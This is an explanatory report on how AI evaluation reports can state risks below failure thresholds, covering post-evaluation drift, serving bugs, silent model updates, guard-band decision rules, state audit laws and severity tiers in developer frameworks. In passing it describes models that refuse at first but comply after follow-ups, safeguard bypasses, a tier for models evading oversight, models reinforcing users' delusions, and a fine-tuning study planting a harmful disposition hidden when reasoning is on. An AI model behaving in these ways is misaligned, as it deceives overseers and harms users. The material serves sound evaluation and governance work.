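# How AI evaluation reports should state risks that are not yet failures

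## What an evaluation covers and what can change before the next one

An evaluation of an AI model is a set of tests that measure what the model can do, how it behaves, or how well its developer's safeguards work. Evaluators give the model questions or staged situations and analyse its responses. An evaluation report gives the test results and its authors' conclusions. A common kind is the system card, which developers often publish with a new model. According to NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026), no standard settles what such a report must include, and there can be little detail on how testers reached a result.

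Developers do much of this testing themselves. Kumari's *As AI scrutiny grows, tech companies strengthen internal safety evaluations* describes in-house programmes at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic that test models before and after release. Outside groups also test models, often with little time. NPR reports that SecureBio, a nonprofit that measures what models can do in biology, had four business days with OpenAI's Astra model before its release. According to a voluntary standard among evaluators, an independent evaluation often needs at least 20 business days.

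The developer usually acts on the results first, by adding safeguards, postponing the release or going ahead with it. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) points out that regulators, researchers and businesses that build on the model increasingly treat published evaluations as evidence about how it behaves. They may read the report months after the tests, and a model that passed may have had a problem that was still growing when it was tested.

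### A small example

Suppose a shop lets an AI assistant handle refund requests, and counts the assistant as failing if more than 3% of test conversations end in a refund the customer was not owed. That 3% is the *limit*, the level of a measured capability, behaviour or failure rate at which a model counts as failing or as needing stronger safeguards. In January, evaluators run 1,000 test conversations. The assistant gives a refund that was not owed in 12 of them, or 1.2%, so it passes.

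All 12 mistakes, however, fall among the 100 longest conversations. Long conversations are a tenth of the shop's traffic in January, and the shop expects them to be a third by May. If the assistant keeps failing in 12% of long conversations and in none of the short ones, its overall rate will pass 3% once long conversations exceed a quarter of the traffic, and will reach 4% in May. The next *full evaluation*, which runs the complete set of tests rather than a lighter check, is due in July. The evaluators therefore have a *pre-failure finding*, a result that breaches no limit now but may do so before the next full evaluation.

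*Severity* is how much harm would follow if the problem occurred or grew. Here it is modest, because each failure costs the price of one order. *Timing* is when the problem should reach the limit, compared with the date of the next full evaluation. Here it should do so some weeks or months before July. *Confidence* is how strongly the evidence supports the finding. Twelve failures in 100 conversations are consistent with a true rate from about 7% to 20%, and at the low end the overall rate in May would be only 2.3%, so the evaluators should not be very sure. A finding about help with a biological weapon, by contrast, could combine grave severity with distant timing and weak evidence. What the shop should do about its assistant is a separate question.

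### Weights do not wear out

A model's weights, the numbers that training sets and that turn an input into an output, stay the same however much the model is used, unless somebody alters them. A mechanic can estimate when a brake pad will be too thin because each stop wears it down, but an evaluator has no such rate of wear to project. The risk can still change, usually because somebody has altered something around the weights, replaced them, or learned something new about them. *Drift* means any change in a deployed model's behaviour or risk after its evaluation, whatever the cause. The shop's growing share of long conversations is drift, though the assistant itself stays the same.

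Whether an old report still applies after later changes depends on what it describes. It may describe the model's weights or the deployed system, which also includes the software that runs the weights, the developer's standing instructions to the model (the system prompt), filters and tools. Readers may also take it to describe a model line, which is the series of versions a developer offers under one family name.

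The version evaluated and the version the public uses can behave differently even on the same day. In *LLM Spirals of Delusion*, Kirgis, Hawriluk and colleagues (2026) held 56 conversations of 20 turns each with ChatGPT-4o and ChatGPT-5, half through the public chat window and half through the API, which programs use to send requests. ChatGPT-4o's harmful behaviour, such as reinforcing a user's delusions, was nearly twice as intense through the API as in the chat window. OpenAI's documentation presents that API version as a way to evaluate the chat version.

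### When the serving software changes or breaks

A model's answers can get worse while its weights stay the same. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) traces several weeks of poor answers from Claude models to three bugs in the company's infrastructure.

On 5 August 2025, a routing error began to send about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for much longer inputs. On 29 August, engineers made a routine change to how they balanced load between servers, and the share rose. It reached 16%, twenty times the initial share, in the worst hour on 31 August. If a test in mid-August had detected the error at 0.8%, that would have been a pre-failure finding. Routing was "sticky", so a user who landed on the wrong server tended to stay there. About 30% of those who used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, in that period had at least one message sent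 to the wrong server. A separate misconfiguration on 25 August occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into answers to English questions.

Misrouting left a report on Sonnet 4's weights as accurate as before, but made it wrong about the deployed system for the requests affected. The share of misrouted requests peaked at about one in six on Anthropic's own service and 0.18% on Amazon's Bedrock, and stayed below 0.0004% on Google's Vertex AI. Anthropic concedes that its evaluations did not capture the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. The episode concerns the quality of answers, and Anthropic gives no figures on whether refusals or other safety behaviour also changed.

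Something similar happened the next spring, caused by product decisions as well as a bug. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* lists three changes. On 4 March 2026 the company lowered the default reasoning effort, which controls how long the model thinks before answering, from high to medium. On 26 March it introduced a bug that kept discarding the model's earlier reasoning once a session had been idle for over an hour. On 16 April it added a line to the system prompt that limited the length of replies. Anthropic had found no problem with that line in weeks of internal testing, but later found a 3% drop on one evaluation when it ran a broader set of tests. InfoQ (2026) reports that Stella Laurenzo audited 6,852 Claude Code session files and found that the tool had shifted from researching first towards editing first, though Anthropic's account does not support all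 of her claims.

The API was unaffected throughout, so an evaluator who tested the same models through it with fixed settings would have had no reason to revise any of their numbers while Claude Code users were getting worse results.

### When the developer updates the model

A model with new weights needs a new report, or at least a reasoned judgement that the old one still holds. But developers often keep the same name when the weights change. Abraham and Bucknall found that DeepSeek's API name "deepseek-chat" covered ten documented releases in nineteen months. A later update can also behave quite differently from the version that evaluators tested, as OpenAI's short-lived GPT-4o update of April 2025 did.

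Outsiders can seldom tell which version a report covers. Abraham and Bucknall scored nine providers on public documents and ordinary API access. Seven published quantitative safety results, but only Anthropic named the tested version by a fixed identifier that a customer could call, and some of its figures for dangerous capabilities were the highest across several internal versions, including some without safeguards. None of the nine gave outsiders a way to confirm that the model answering their requests was the one in the report. For example, OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 uses the labels "gpt-5-thinking" and "gpt-5-main", while the API offers dated versions such as "gpt-5-2025-08-07", and the card does not match the labels to the versions. One person did the scoring and a co-author checked the evidence, so a second rater might change a few marks. The finding that no provider let outsiders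 confirm the model looks more reliable, because Abraham and Bucknall searched specifically for counterexamples.

Researchers noticed this kind of drift early. Kaplan (2026), in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, recalls that Lingjiao Chen, Matei Zaharia and James Zou compared the March and June 2023 versions of GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 and reported large changes on several tasks. They also asked the same version twice and found that its answers differed 2.8% or 7.0% of the time. Any claim of drift has to show a change larger than this kind of noise. Kirgis and colleagues compared two measurements of "gpt-5-chat-latest" taken two months apart in 2025 and found that the balance of harmful and helpful behaviour had reversed. This is more troubling for readers of reports because the name had stayed the same, whereas the 2023 versions were openly different.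 The earlier measurement came from another project's run, and a name ending in "latest" can refer to different versions over time. Still, an evaluator who had cited the first result under that name would have been badly wrong by the time of the second.

The best measurement of how often such changes occur comes from Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues (2025), in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*. They sent the single letter "x" to 189 API endpoints across 10 providers every hour for more than four months, and recorded the probabilities that each model gave to its most likely first tokens (words or pieces of words). These values vary even when nothing has changed, so the team averaged the logarithm of each token's probability over 24 samples, compared that with the next 24, and took the mean absolute difference across tokens. They flagged a change only when this difference exceeded a fixed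 minimum and was at least 12 standard deviations above its recent average.

They found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints, or 0.86 per endpoint per year. At that rate, an endpoint would change about 0.4 times on average between two full evaluations six months apart. Rates varied widely by provider. Fireworks, which hosts other developers' models, had a rate of 2.2 a year, while OpenAI's 19 endpoints showed no changes. Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models whose weights are public, where a user might expect the most stability. No provider confirmed a particular change, though Nebius replied that it makes changes regularly. The method cannot distinguish new weights from new chips or software. A shift in the probabilities after "x" is a good reason to check a model again, but it is only weak evidence that the model has become more dangerous.

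### New tools, outside ingenuity and successors

Some changes need no action by the developer. If the refund assistant could at first only propose refunds to a clerk, and the shop later lets it pay them directly, its error rate stays the same but each error now costs money. The January report still applies to the model's weights but no longer to the deployed system, because the errors have become more severe. Developers try to allow for such changes. Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) commits the company to testing models with the kinds of added software and computing power that people are likely to use with them. A report covers later tools only to the extent that the evaluators predicted them correctly.

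Outsiders may also get more out of the same weights than the evaluators did. A test result depends partly on elicitation, the effort evaluators put into drawing out a model's capabilities through prompts, tools and computing time. Google acknowledges that other actors may put significantly more effort into elicitation than its own assessors do. If those actors get better results, the old score is still an accurate record of what the testers obtained, but it is no longer a safe estimate of the most the model can do.

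Safeguards have the same weakness. Kumari cites Anthropic's warning that a model may refuse a request at first but comply after several follow-up questions, so a report based on single questions can overstate how reliably the model refuses. If someone publishes a reliable way past a safeguard, the report's claims about that safeguard no longer hold wherever it is used, but its claims about capability remain valid.

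A successor needs its own evaluation, and Google requires one before the first external release of a new frontier model. It is less clear when to re-test after smaller revisions. The old report is still useful for tracking the model line. If a measured capability has climbed towards a limit over several versions, the next version may well cross it, and readers can see that trend only if they keep the earlier reports. The old report also still applies to customers who use the old model after its successor arrives. Anthropic retired Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but Abraham and Bucknall note that Amazon's Bedrock listed it until 10 September, 143 days later.

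### Latent defects and drift

A *latent defect* is a fault that is present when the evaluators run their tests but is not yet doing harm. Drift begins after the tests. A wider or cleverer test in January could have found a latent defect, but no January test can detect a software change made in March. For drift, the evaluators can at best state the conditions under which their results hold.

Anthropic's third bug of 2025 involved both a latent defect, in a compiler, and drift, when engineers removed the workaround that hid it. In December 2024 the company had noticed that its software for Google's TPU chips sometimes dropped the most probable next token, and had added the workaround. In late August 2025 its engineers rewrote the code, believed they had removed the cause, and took the workaround out. This exposed a deeper fault in the compiler, the program that translates the code for the chips.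 With certain models and batch sizes, a shortcut for finding the most probable tokens now returned completely wrong results, and Anthropic confirmed damage to Claude Haiku 3.5. Someone testing the service in the spring of 2025 would have correctly reported normal answers, with no sign that they depended on the workaround.

A defect can also be in the weights. Kaplan trained two small open models further on medical advice and varied the share of it that was subtly harmful. When one of them, Qwen3.5-9B, reasoned before answering, its answers were indistinguishable from those of a model trained only on correct advice until the harmful share exceeded three-quarters; the difference appeared at 90%. With reasoning off, the same weights gave steadily worse answers as the harmful share rose. Kaplan calls this drift, which is accurate if the evaluation report was written before the extra training.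 If the report was written afterwards by evaluators who tested only with reasoning on, it is a latent defect that an operator could expose by turning reasoning off.

Kaplan deliberately induced the problem in small models, so the experiment does not show how common such defects are in commercial systems. But the trigger is ordinary, since operators shorten or switch off reasoning to save time and money. On 4 March 2026, Anthropic lowered a similar setting in Claude Code for everyone who kept the default. Users complained that the tool seemed less intelligent, but Anthropic does not describe any change in the tool's disposition.

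## Pass-or-fail verdicts and what they leave out

The shop's January report could give its result in one word, "pass". This is a *binary verdict*, a statement with two possible values, such as pass or fail. A binary verdict is short and easy to act on, but to interpret it, a reader has to know how the evaluator compared the result with the limit and which value is favorable.

### The rule behind the verdict

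Laboratories that test weights and measuring instruments have detailed conventions for such comparisons. ILAC, the global association for accrediting laboratories, explains them in its *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019). A *decision rule* describes how a laboratory takes measurement uncertainty into account when it states whether something meets a requirement. This definition comes from ISO/IEC 17025, the standard on which international laboratory accreditation is based, according to *LAB 48 Decision rules and statements of conformity* (2023), guidance from the United Kingdom's accreditation service, UKAS.

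Under the simplest rule, *simple acceptance*, the laboratory compares the measured value with the limit without allowing for uncertainty. If the measurement falls exactly on the limit, and errors are as likely to be high as low, there is a 50% chance that the true value is outside the limit.

ILAC expects the laboratory and its customer to agree on the pass-or-fail rule before measurement begins, because the same measurement can pass under one rule and fail under another. Under ISO/IEC 17025, the laboratory's report must also identify the results the verdict covers, the requirements they meet or miss, and usually the rule applied. No such standard governs AI evaluation reports, so a bare "pass" in a system card could be based on any rule, including one the authors chose after seeing the results.

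### When "pass" is bad news

A pass is good news in certification, but it can be bad news in a test of dangerous capabilities, where a model passes by doing dangerous tasks well. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 1.0* (2024), since replaced, used the word in this second sense. It set limits called Critical Capability Levels (CCLs), at which a model without mitigations may pose a heightened risk of severe harm. The company planned "early warning evaluations" with a "pass" condition, which would flag that a model might reach a CCL before the next round of tests. Such a condition is an alert threshold, a level set below a limit to give warning.

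Under Google DeepMind's framework, the company would write a response plan if a model passed an evaluation. If suitable safeguards were not ready, it would put further deployment or development on hold, or add measures such as more precise tests. A customer who heard that a model had "passed its biosecurity evaluations" and assumed it was safe would have mistaken a warning for reassurance. "Fail" is also confusing, because it is reassuring when a model is too weak to pass. Evaluators can avoid the confusion by stating what the model did and where the limit lies, as in "solved 12 of 40 tasks, against a limit of 20".

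### Guard bands

A laboratory can accept fewer bad items by requiring measurements to clear the limit by some margin, called a *guard band*. ILAC defines its width as w = TL − AL, where TL is the tolerance limit (the real requirement) and AL is the stricter acceptance limit that the laboratory applies to its measurements.

The width of the guard band is often a multiple of the expanded uncertainty, U. The true value should lie within U of the measured one about 95% of the time. A guard band of U keeps the chance that an accepted item is outside the limit below 2.5%. A band of 0.83 U keeps it below 5%, and a band of 3 U below one in a million. These figures hold if measurement errors follow a normal distribution.

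This protection increases the risk of rejecting good items. ISO/IEC's *Uncertainty of measurement* (2012) calls that risk the producer's risk, and the risk of accepting a bad item the consumer's risk. The guide also appears as JCGM's *Evaluation of measurement data* (2012), and ILAC quotes its warning that a binary rule that reduces the consumer's risk always increases the producer's.

The band can also lie above the limit. ILAC describes a speeding rule under which police must be 99.9% certain that a driver exceeded the limit, so the margin works in the driver's favour. The World Anti-Doping Agency likewise adds a margin above its threshold. Both rules are meant mainly to avoid accusing an innocent person. With a dangerous capability, the worse mistake is usually to clear a model that is over the limit, which is a reason to put the band below the limit. A regulator deciding whether to fine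 a developer might reasonably want the band above it.

A guard band also allows for more than two answers. ILAC sets out a four-way statement:

- *Pass*: the result is below the limit by more than the guard band.
- *Conditional pass*: the result is below the limit but inside the guard band.
- *Conditional fail*: the result is above the limit by no more than the width of the guard band.
- *Fail*: the result is above the limit by more than that.

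### A thousand trials and a 2% limit

Suppose a model counts as failing if it misbehaves in more than 2% of trials, and evaluators run 1,000 trials. For a true rate of 2%, U is 1.96 × √(0.02 × 0.98 / 1,000), or about 0.87 percentage points. With a guard band of that width, a model passes if it misbehaves in 11 or fewer trials and fails if it misbehaves in 29 or more. The table shows four possible results with their 95% Wilson intervals, a standard way to give the range of true rates that fit an observed proportion.

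| Failures in 1,000 trials | 95% interval for the true rate | Simple acceptance | Binary verdict with guard band | Four-way statement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 0.4–1.6% | Pass | Pass | Pass |
| 16 | 1.0–2.6% | Pass | Fail | Conditional pass |
| 25 | 1.7–3.7% | Fail | Fail | Conditional fail |
| 40 | 3.0–5.4% | Fail | Fail | Fail |

Simple acceptance gives the same verdict to the results with 8 and 16 failures, though only the result with 8 is good evidence that the model is within the limit. It also gives the same verdict to the results with 25 and 40 failures. But it gives different verdicts to the results with 16 and 25, although their intervals overlap from 1.7% to 2.6% and the two models may have the same true failure rate.

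A guard band with a binary verdict groups the results differently. The model with 16 failures, which is more likely than not within the limit, now gets the same "fail" verdict as the model with 40, which fails about twice as often as the limit allows. Developers would quickly notice the producer's risk, because a model with a true failure rate of 1.2%, well within the limit, would record 12 or more failures, and so get a "fail" verdict, in just over half of all such tests.

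On the other hand, simple acceptance rewards weak testing. An evaluator who runs 50 trials and sees no failures can report a pass, although a true failure rate of 7% would still fit the evidence. With the guard band, an evaluator who saw no failures would need at least 189 trials to report a pass. To address this, laboratories sometimes require a minimum precision before they give a verdict. One of ILAC's sample rules allows simple acceptance only if U is less than a third of the limit, which would take about 1,700 trials in this example.

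All these figures are valid only if the trials are independent and resemble real use. Ten rewordings of the same question are not ten independent trials, so an evaluator who counts them that way will report an interval that is too narrow. Poor elicitation is a harder problem for capability tests. It lowers scores, and repeating the same weak prompts thousands of times measures the lowered score more precisely without correcting it. A guard band calculated from the number of trials does not account for this error.

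### Why a guard band does not cover later change

The refund assistant shows the main gap, which is that a verdict on the current rate leaves out an expected rise. The assistant's limit was 3%. For 1,000 trials at that rate, U is about 1.1 percentage points, so with a guard band the shop would accept anything up to about 1.9%. The assistant's 1.2% gets a plain pass on both the binary and four-way statements, yet the evaluators expect its rate to reach 4% in May. More trials in January would not help, because they would only confirm more firmly that the January rate was about 1.2%.

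A model with 16 failures in 1,000 trials against a 2% limit gets a conditional pass, even if it isn't getting worse. If the evaluators ran 10,000 trials and the failure rate held at 1.6%, the guard band would shrink to about 0.3 points and the same model would get a plain pass. "Conditional" therefore describes the evaluators' confidence that the model meets the limit, and a customer who reads it as "likely to fail soon" has misunderstood it.

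Evaluators could widen the band to allow for expected change, but they would first need to forecast how fast the rate will move, and the formula for U does not include such a forecast. The four statements also don't describe severity, which some reports put into separate tiers. Sixteen failures could be slightly rude replies or leaks of customers' card numbers.

### The case for a single verdict

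Even so, someone usually has to choose between two options, in this case keeping the shop's assistant running or switching it off. If the evaluators report a conditional pass, the shop's manager still has to make that choice, but without a rule. In the example with the 2% limit, this would happen for every result from 12 to 28 failures. A pass-or-fail rule settles the choice before anyone knows which product it will hurt.

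A pass-or-fail verdict is also easier to enforce. A regulator can take the recorded number of failures, apply the agreed rule, and check whether the evaluator reached the right verdict. It is much harder to show that an evaluator was wrong to write that a model "performs well overall, with some opportunities for improvement". Developers who pay for evaluations have an interest in such wording, and requiring a verdict makes it harder for evaluators to offer it.

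Reports that only disclose findings raise a related worry. *AI System Evaluations* (2024), from the US government's National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), cites a comment from the company Generally Intelligent that disclosure requirements without consequences can be a "decoy". A list of candid findings could be such a decoy if it obliges nobody to act.

### The case against it

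The most obvious problem with pass-or-fail verdicts is that they leave out useful information. If four successive versions of a model fail in 0.4%, 0.9%, 1.5% and 1.9% of trials, reports that give only verdicts against a 2% limit will show four passes. A reader with the rates would see that the next version may well fail. The verdicts would also be no use to a hospital that needed a rate below 0.5%. Evaluators can easily fix this by printing the rate and its interval beside the verdict. For some measurements, ILAC goes further and has the laboratory report the value and its uncertainty without a verdict.

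The effect of pass-or-fail verdicts on developers' effort is harder to correct. A developer whose model fails in 2.4% of trials has a strong reason to reduce the rate to 1.9%, and much less reason to go on to 0.5%. Repeating the test may also be cheaper than fixing the model. A model with a true failure rate of 2.5% will fail 20 times or fewer, and so pass under simple acceptance, in about 18% of 1,000-trial tests. If the developer ran the test five times and reported the best result, the model would pass about 63% of the time. A guard band helps because the same model would fail 11 times or fewer in only about one in a thousand tests. It helps more if the developer has to disclose every run.

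NTIA also reports commenters' warnings that audits can result in "rote checklist compliance, industry capture, and audit-washing". Ellen Goodman and Julia Trehu coined "audit-washing" for the use of weak audit criteria to misrepresent an AI system. These objections apply to audits in general, including those with detailed reports, but a one-word verdict makes weak criteria easier to hide because a reader who sees only "pass" cannot judge how hard the test was.

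Overall, the arguments support keeping a binary verdict wherever someone has to act on it, and publishing the numbers beside it. Most objections to verdicts apply only when the verdict is given alone.

### Why a certifier might prefer coarse grades

Certifiers often measure quality finely and then publish only a pass. Two papers in economics give quite different explanations.

Alessandro Lizzeri's *Information Revelation and Certification Intermediaries* (1999) models a market in which a seller knows the quality of a product and buyers do not. A single certifier can measure the quality exactly, and it commits in advance to a fee and a disclosure rule. Buyers pay what they expect the product to be worth and treat a missing certificate as a sign of low quality. Under these assumptions, the certifier maximises its income by revealing only whether the product meets a minimum standard.

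Suppose, for example, that quality is spread evenly from 0 to 100, and a product is worth its quality in dollars. If the certifier gives everyone the same certificate, buyers will pay $50, the average, for a certified product. They expect every seller to have a certificate, so suppose they assume the worst about a seller without one and pay nothing. Even the worst seller will then pay a fee of up to $50. If the certifier publishes exact scores instead, weak sellers don't get certified, and buyers pay the average quality of that group for an uncertified product. The certifier's best fee is then $25. Only the better half of sellers pay it, because the rest do better by selling uncertified at $25. The certifier earns an average of $12.50 per seller in the market, a quarter of the $50 it could earn by giving everyone the same certificate. Lizzeri also found that competition between certifiers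 can lead to full disclosure.

Rick Harbaugh and Eric Rasmusen, in *Coarse Grades* (2018), assume that a certifier wants to inform the public and that sellers can choose whether to pay for certification. Exact grades discourage sellers of middling quality from applying, because they would be paying to publicize a mediocre grade. A coarser scale attracts more of these sellers, so the public can learn more overall. In some circumstances, pass-or-fail grading is the most informative scheme.

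In the same invented market, if certification costs a seller $40 and grades are exact, only sellers with a quality above 80 apply, and the typical error in buyers' estimates (the root-mean-square error) is about 21 points. With a pass mark of 50, half of all sellers apply and the error falls to about 14 points. If certification costs $20, exact grades attract 60% of sellers and the error is about 7 points, so the pass mark becomes the worse choice. Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument for pass-or-fail therefore depends on how many sellers exact grading would deter.

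Only some of these premises hold for AI evaluators paid by developers. Developers generally know more about their models than customers do, but evaluators cannot measure quality exactly, especially when they have only a few days, as SecureBio did. A coarse report may therefore reflect coarse evidence rather than a commercial motive.

Lizzeri's assumption about buyers also looks weak. Customers readily buy models that only the developer has tested, so a missing certificate hurts a developer much less than it does in his model, and evaluators have less power over price. There are also several evaluators, where his model has one, though a developer can choose which of them get access. Competition would push evaluators towards fuller reports if customers rewarded detail, but a developer with a mediocre model would prefer the evaluator that discloses least. Lizzeri's paper gives a good reason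 to watch what paid evaluators leave out, but it is a poor basis for predicting how much they will omit.

Harbaugh and Rasmusen's argument applies best where evaluation is voluntary, as many external pre-release tests still are. When the law requires an audit, developers cannot opt out, so the risk of discouraging them from taking part is no longer a reason to use coarse grades.

### What Illinois and California require auditors to state

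According to the law firm Skadden's *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026), Illinois is the first state to require independent audits of the developers of the most advanced models. From 2028, the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) requires developers to hire an independent auditor every year if they have annual revenue above $500 million and train models with more than 10²⁶ computing operations.

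The auditor's report must contain both a verdict and findings. The verdict is whether the developer has "substantially complied" with the act's section on safety frameworks. The findings must describe and explain any material deviations, include any recommendations for improving the developer's compliance processes, and assess its internal controls in detail. The auditor must also set out the method and the information reviewed and disclose conflicts of interest, and the lead auditor must sign to certify the results. The developer then has 30 days to publish a summary and a redacted copy. Because the verdict is about substantial compliance, the auditor can overlook small lapses when reaching it but must still report material ones in the findings.

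However, the verdict concerns the developer's compliance, not the safety of its model. The section requires each large developer to write and follow its own safety framework, in which it sets thresholds for dangerous capabilities. NTIA quotes a similar complaint from the AFL-CIO Technology Institute, a labour organisation, that certifications generally show only whether a developer followed guidelines set by the developer or its industry. A developer could find that a model is just below one of its thresholds, follow its framework fully, and properly receive a clean verdict. The near miss might appear in the summary of risk assessments that the developer itself must publish when it releases the model.

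California's AB 1405, enacted in September 2026, regulates auditors who assess whether a company's controls for an AI system meet state law. From 2029, they must register before doing such work. The text, reproduced in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), requires the audit report to list findings but does not require an overall verdict. The report must give the audit's scope, its results and the basis for them, and, where appropriate, measures to address each deficiency. It must also describe whether the company has followed its own safety standards within the audit's scope, which is the closest thing to a verdict. The auditor also signs a statement certifying only that the audit followed the law's requirements. Licensed accountants may follow their own professional standards instead, provided the report covers the same subjects.

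AB 1405 also requires the auditor to describe the audit's limitations, including anything in scope that the auditor did not assess and any material gaps in evidence or access. This helps readers judge how much confidence to place in the findings. The Illinois act does not require such a description, though an auditor could include some of the same information when describing the method.

SB 813, the other California law, requires neither a verdict nor findings. The enacted text, in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), creates a process for designating "independent verification organizations", auditors with proven expertise in assessing AI risks. These must report each year on their own standards and methods, but the law does not prescribe what they must write about a model. Developers do not have to hire one. In a lawsuit over harm from an AI system, an audit that followed a standard identified under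 the law is relevant but not conclusive. According to a California State Assembly analysis of an earlier draft, these organisations would be able to assess whether a system goes beyond minimum compliance, which would have allowed a grade above a bare pass. The enacted text mentions no such grade.

The laws also differ on auditors' pay. The Illinois General Assembly barred developers from making payment depend on the audit's results, and SB 813 sets the same condition for designated organisations. AB 1405 does not explicitly ban such deals, although its general rule on independence might cover them. None of these provisions removes an auditor's interest in being hired again the following year.

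An auditor who found something like the refund assistant's growing error rate could report it under any of the three laws, but might not have to. In Illinois, the auditor would have to report it only if it involved a breach of the act's requirements, including the developer's own framework. Under AB 1405, the duty to report it would depend on whether the auditor considered a problem still below its limit a "deficiency", a word missing from the law's list of definitions. None of the laws requires an auditor to estimate when a problem might reach the limit.

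## Severity: how graded tiers are defined and what they hide

The refund assistant passes a 3% limit if it pays refunds that customers are not owed in 1.2% of conversations, and it would also pass if it leaked a customer's card number at that rate. Evaluators can show that the leak is worse by assigning each finding a *graded tier*, one of three or more ordered categories such as low, medium, high and critical.

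A meaningful severity tier needs a stated harm, a boundary that a test can locate, and a different response on each side of that boundary. Suppose the shop calls the assistant's errors "serious" once they cost more than $10,000 a month, and promises that a clerk will then approve every refund. Anyone with access to the accounts can check whether the label fits, and everyone knows what changes when it does. If the shop had promised only "appropriate care" over "serious" errors, readers would learn little from the label except that somebody was worried.

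*Risk Tiers* (Caputo, Campos and colleagues, 2025) defines tiers as categories of expected harm for which a developer fixes its safeguards in advance. The memo reports on a meeting of experts that the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative convened to work towards a common standard. Existing schemes only partly meet this definition, and the boundary between tiers often causes the most trouble.

### From four levels to two at OpenAI

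OpenAI (2023) initially defined four levels, from low to critical, for each of four risks: cyberattacks; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; persuasion; and model autonomy. The company expected that tracking these levels would help it anticipate growing threats and choose suitable safeguards. It would develop a model further only if the risk after safeguards was high or lower, and release it only if that risk was medium or lower, so the distinction between low and medium did not affect release.

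Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) keeps only two tiers, High and Critical, or three if one counts models below High. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches High needs adequate safeguards before release. One that reaches Critical also needs them during development, and OpenAI will halt further development until it has specified those safeguards. OpenAI defines "severe harm" as death or grave injury for thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

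The boundaries between tiers are less clear. A model is High in cybersecurity if it removes "existing bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations", for example by automating whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a commentary on the change, calls this threshold vague and points out that a model might greatly help human attackers before it automates anything. The 2023 version of the framework was sometimes more concrete. A model reached medium in cybersecurity if it made attackers more productive at key tasks by a set amount, such as a more than twofold time saving.

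The main objection to dropping the lower levels is that they showed how far a model was from danger. When a line of models moved from low to medium, readers could see that its capability was growing before any new safeguard was due. In OpenAI's defence, almost any capable new model would now be rated at least medium, so the label would give readers very little information.

Events in 2026 give some support to the objection. OpenAI had assessed earlier models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, at High for cybersecurity. In August it concluded that its unreleased Astra model might have reached Critical, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*, and in September it confirmed that level. Readers who followed only the tiers would have seen the change from "High" to "Critical" but not how far each model had moved between them. Adding a level between the two would have helped,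 though less than publishing a score.

The revision also left a gap between the levels. In 2023, a model that enabled an expert to develop a novel CBRN threat was High, because OpenAI regarded even a weak novel threat as a leading indicator of catastrophic ones. In 2025, High covers helping novices with known biological or chemical threats, and Critical covers helping experts create highly dangerous new ones, or creating them without human help. A model that could help an expert create a weak new threat, but could not help a novice with a known one, would have been High in 2023 and is below High in 2025. Such a model may never exist, since whatever helps the expert would probably help the novice too. Persuasion no longer has a tier, because OpenAI now deals with it outside the framework.

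OpenAI told reporters in August 2026 that it was rewriting the framework, now that models were approaching or reaching its critical thresholds. It does not appear to have published the new version by early December. Its 18 November post, *Managing frontier AI risk*, arranges safeguards by stage, from research through internal use to release. As far as outsiders can tell, the two levels from 2025 still apply.

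### "Significant" harm and "severe" harm

Google, by contrast, added a tier. Its Critical Capability Levels (CCLs) mark capabilities that could lead to severe harm. In April 2026 it introduced Tracked Capability Levels (TCLs) for lower capabilities that could lead to "significant" harm. So far it has one TCL for CBRN weapons and one for stealth and situational awareness, meaning a model's ability to evade basic oversight and find out how its developer is using it. Cyberattacks and harmful manipulation have only a CCL, so no tier covers models that could do lesser harm in those areas.

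When a model reaches either kind of level, Google assesses the risk that remains after safeguards. For a CCL, it also requires a safety case, a structured argument that the remaining risk is acceptable, and recommends a level of security for the model's weights.

Google's two CBRN levels both concern help for people with low to medium resources, and they differ mainly in whether the resulting harm would be significant or severe. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a post by a team member at the research organisation GovAI, criticises Google for not explaining the distinction in practice. Two evaluators could agree that a model might enable a chemical attack that killed 300 people and still disagree about the model's tier. OpenAI's definition of severe harm would exclude 300 deaths, but it applies only to OpenAI's own tiers.

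The same post describes the stealth level as vague. A model reaches it when Google "cannot rule out" that the model would significantly undermine human control. This wording mixes severity with confidence, because a model could reach the level either by being dangerous or by being hard to test. The post still supports TCLs because they lead Google to act on lesser harms before a model could cause severe ones. It also distinguishes TCLs from Google's alert thresholds, which indicate that a model is approaching a CCL.

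Anthropic divides chemical and biological risk by the novelty of the weapon. Its CB-1 threshold covers help with known weapons, and CB-2 covers help with novel ones. Testers can probably judge novelty more easily than predict a death toll, but novelty is an imperfect guide to severity because a well-known pathogen could easily kill more people than a weak new one.

### Yellow and red lines

In *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, Shanghai AI Lab (2025) tested 18 models and sorted them into green, yellow and red zones, using a framework developed with Concordia AI, a social enterprise that works on AI safety. The yellow line is an early warning, and the red line is an intolerable threshold. A developer can deploy a model in the green zone as usual, with monitoring. In the yellow zone it should strengthen safeguards and control deployment, and in the red zone it should suspend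 development, deployment or both.

Yellow therefore differs from Google's lower tier. A yellow model has moved closer to an intolerable outcome, while a model at a TCL could cause a lesser harm and might never progress beyond that level. Treating the two as equivalent "middle" grades would confuse how near a harm is with how severe it is.

No model crossed a red line. Most were yellow for persuasion and manipulation, and all were green for cyber offence. However, the laboratory noticed that newer models had gradually worse safety scores for cyber offence. This may well be a pre-failure finding, but a reader who saw only "green" would conclude that the risk was manageable and would not learn that it was growing.

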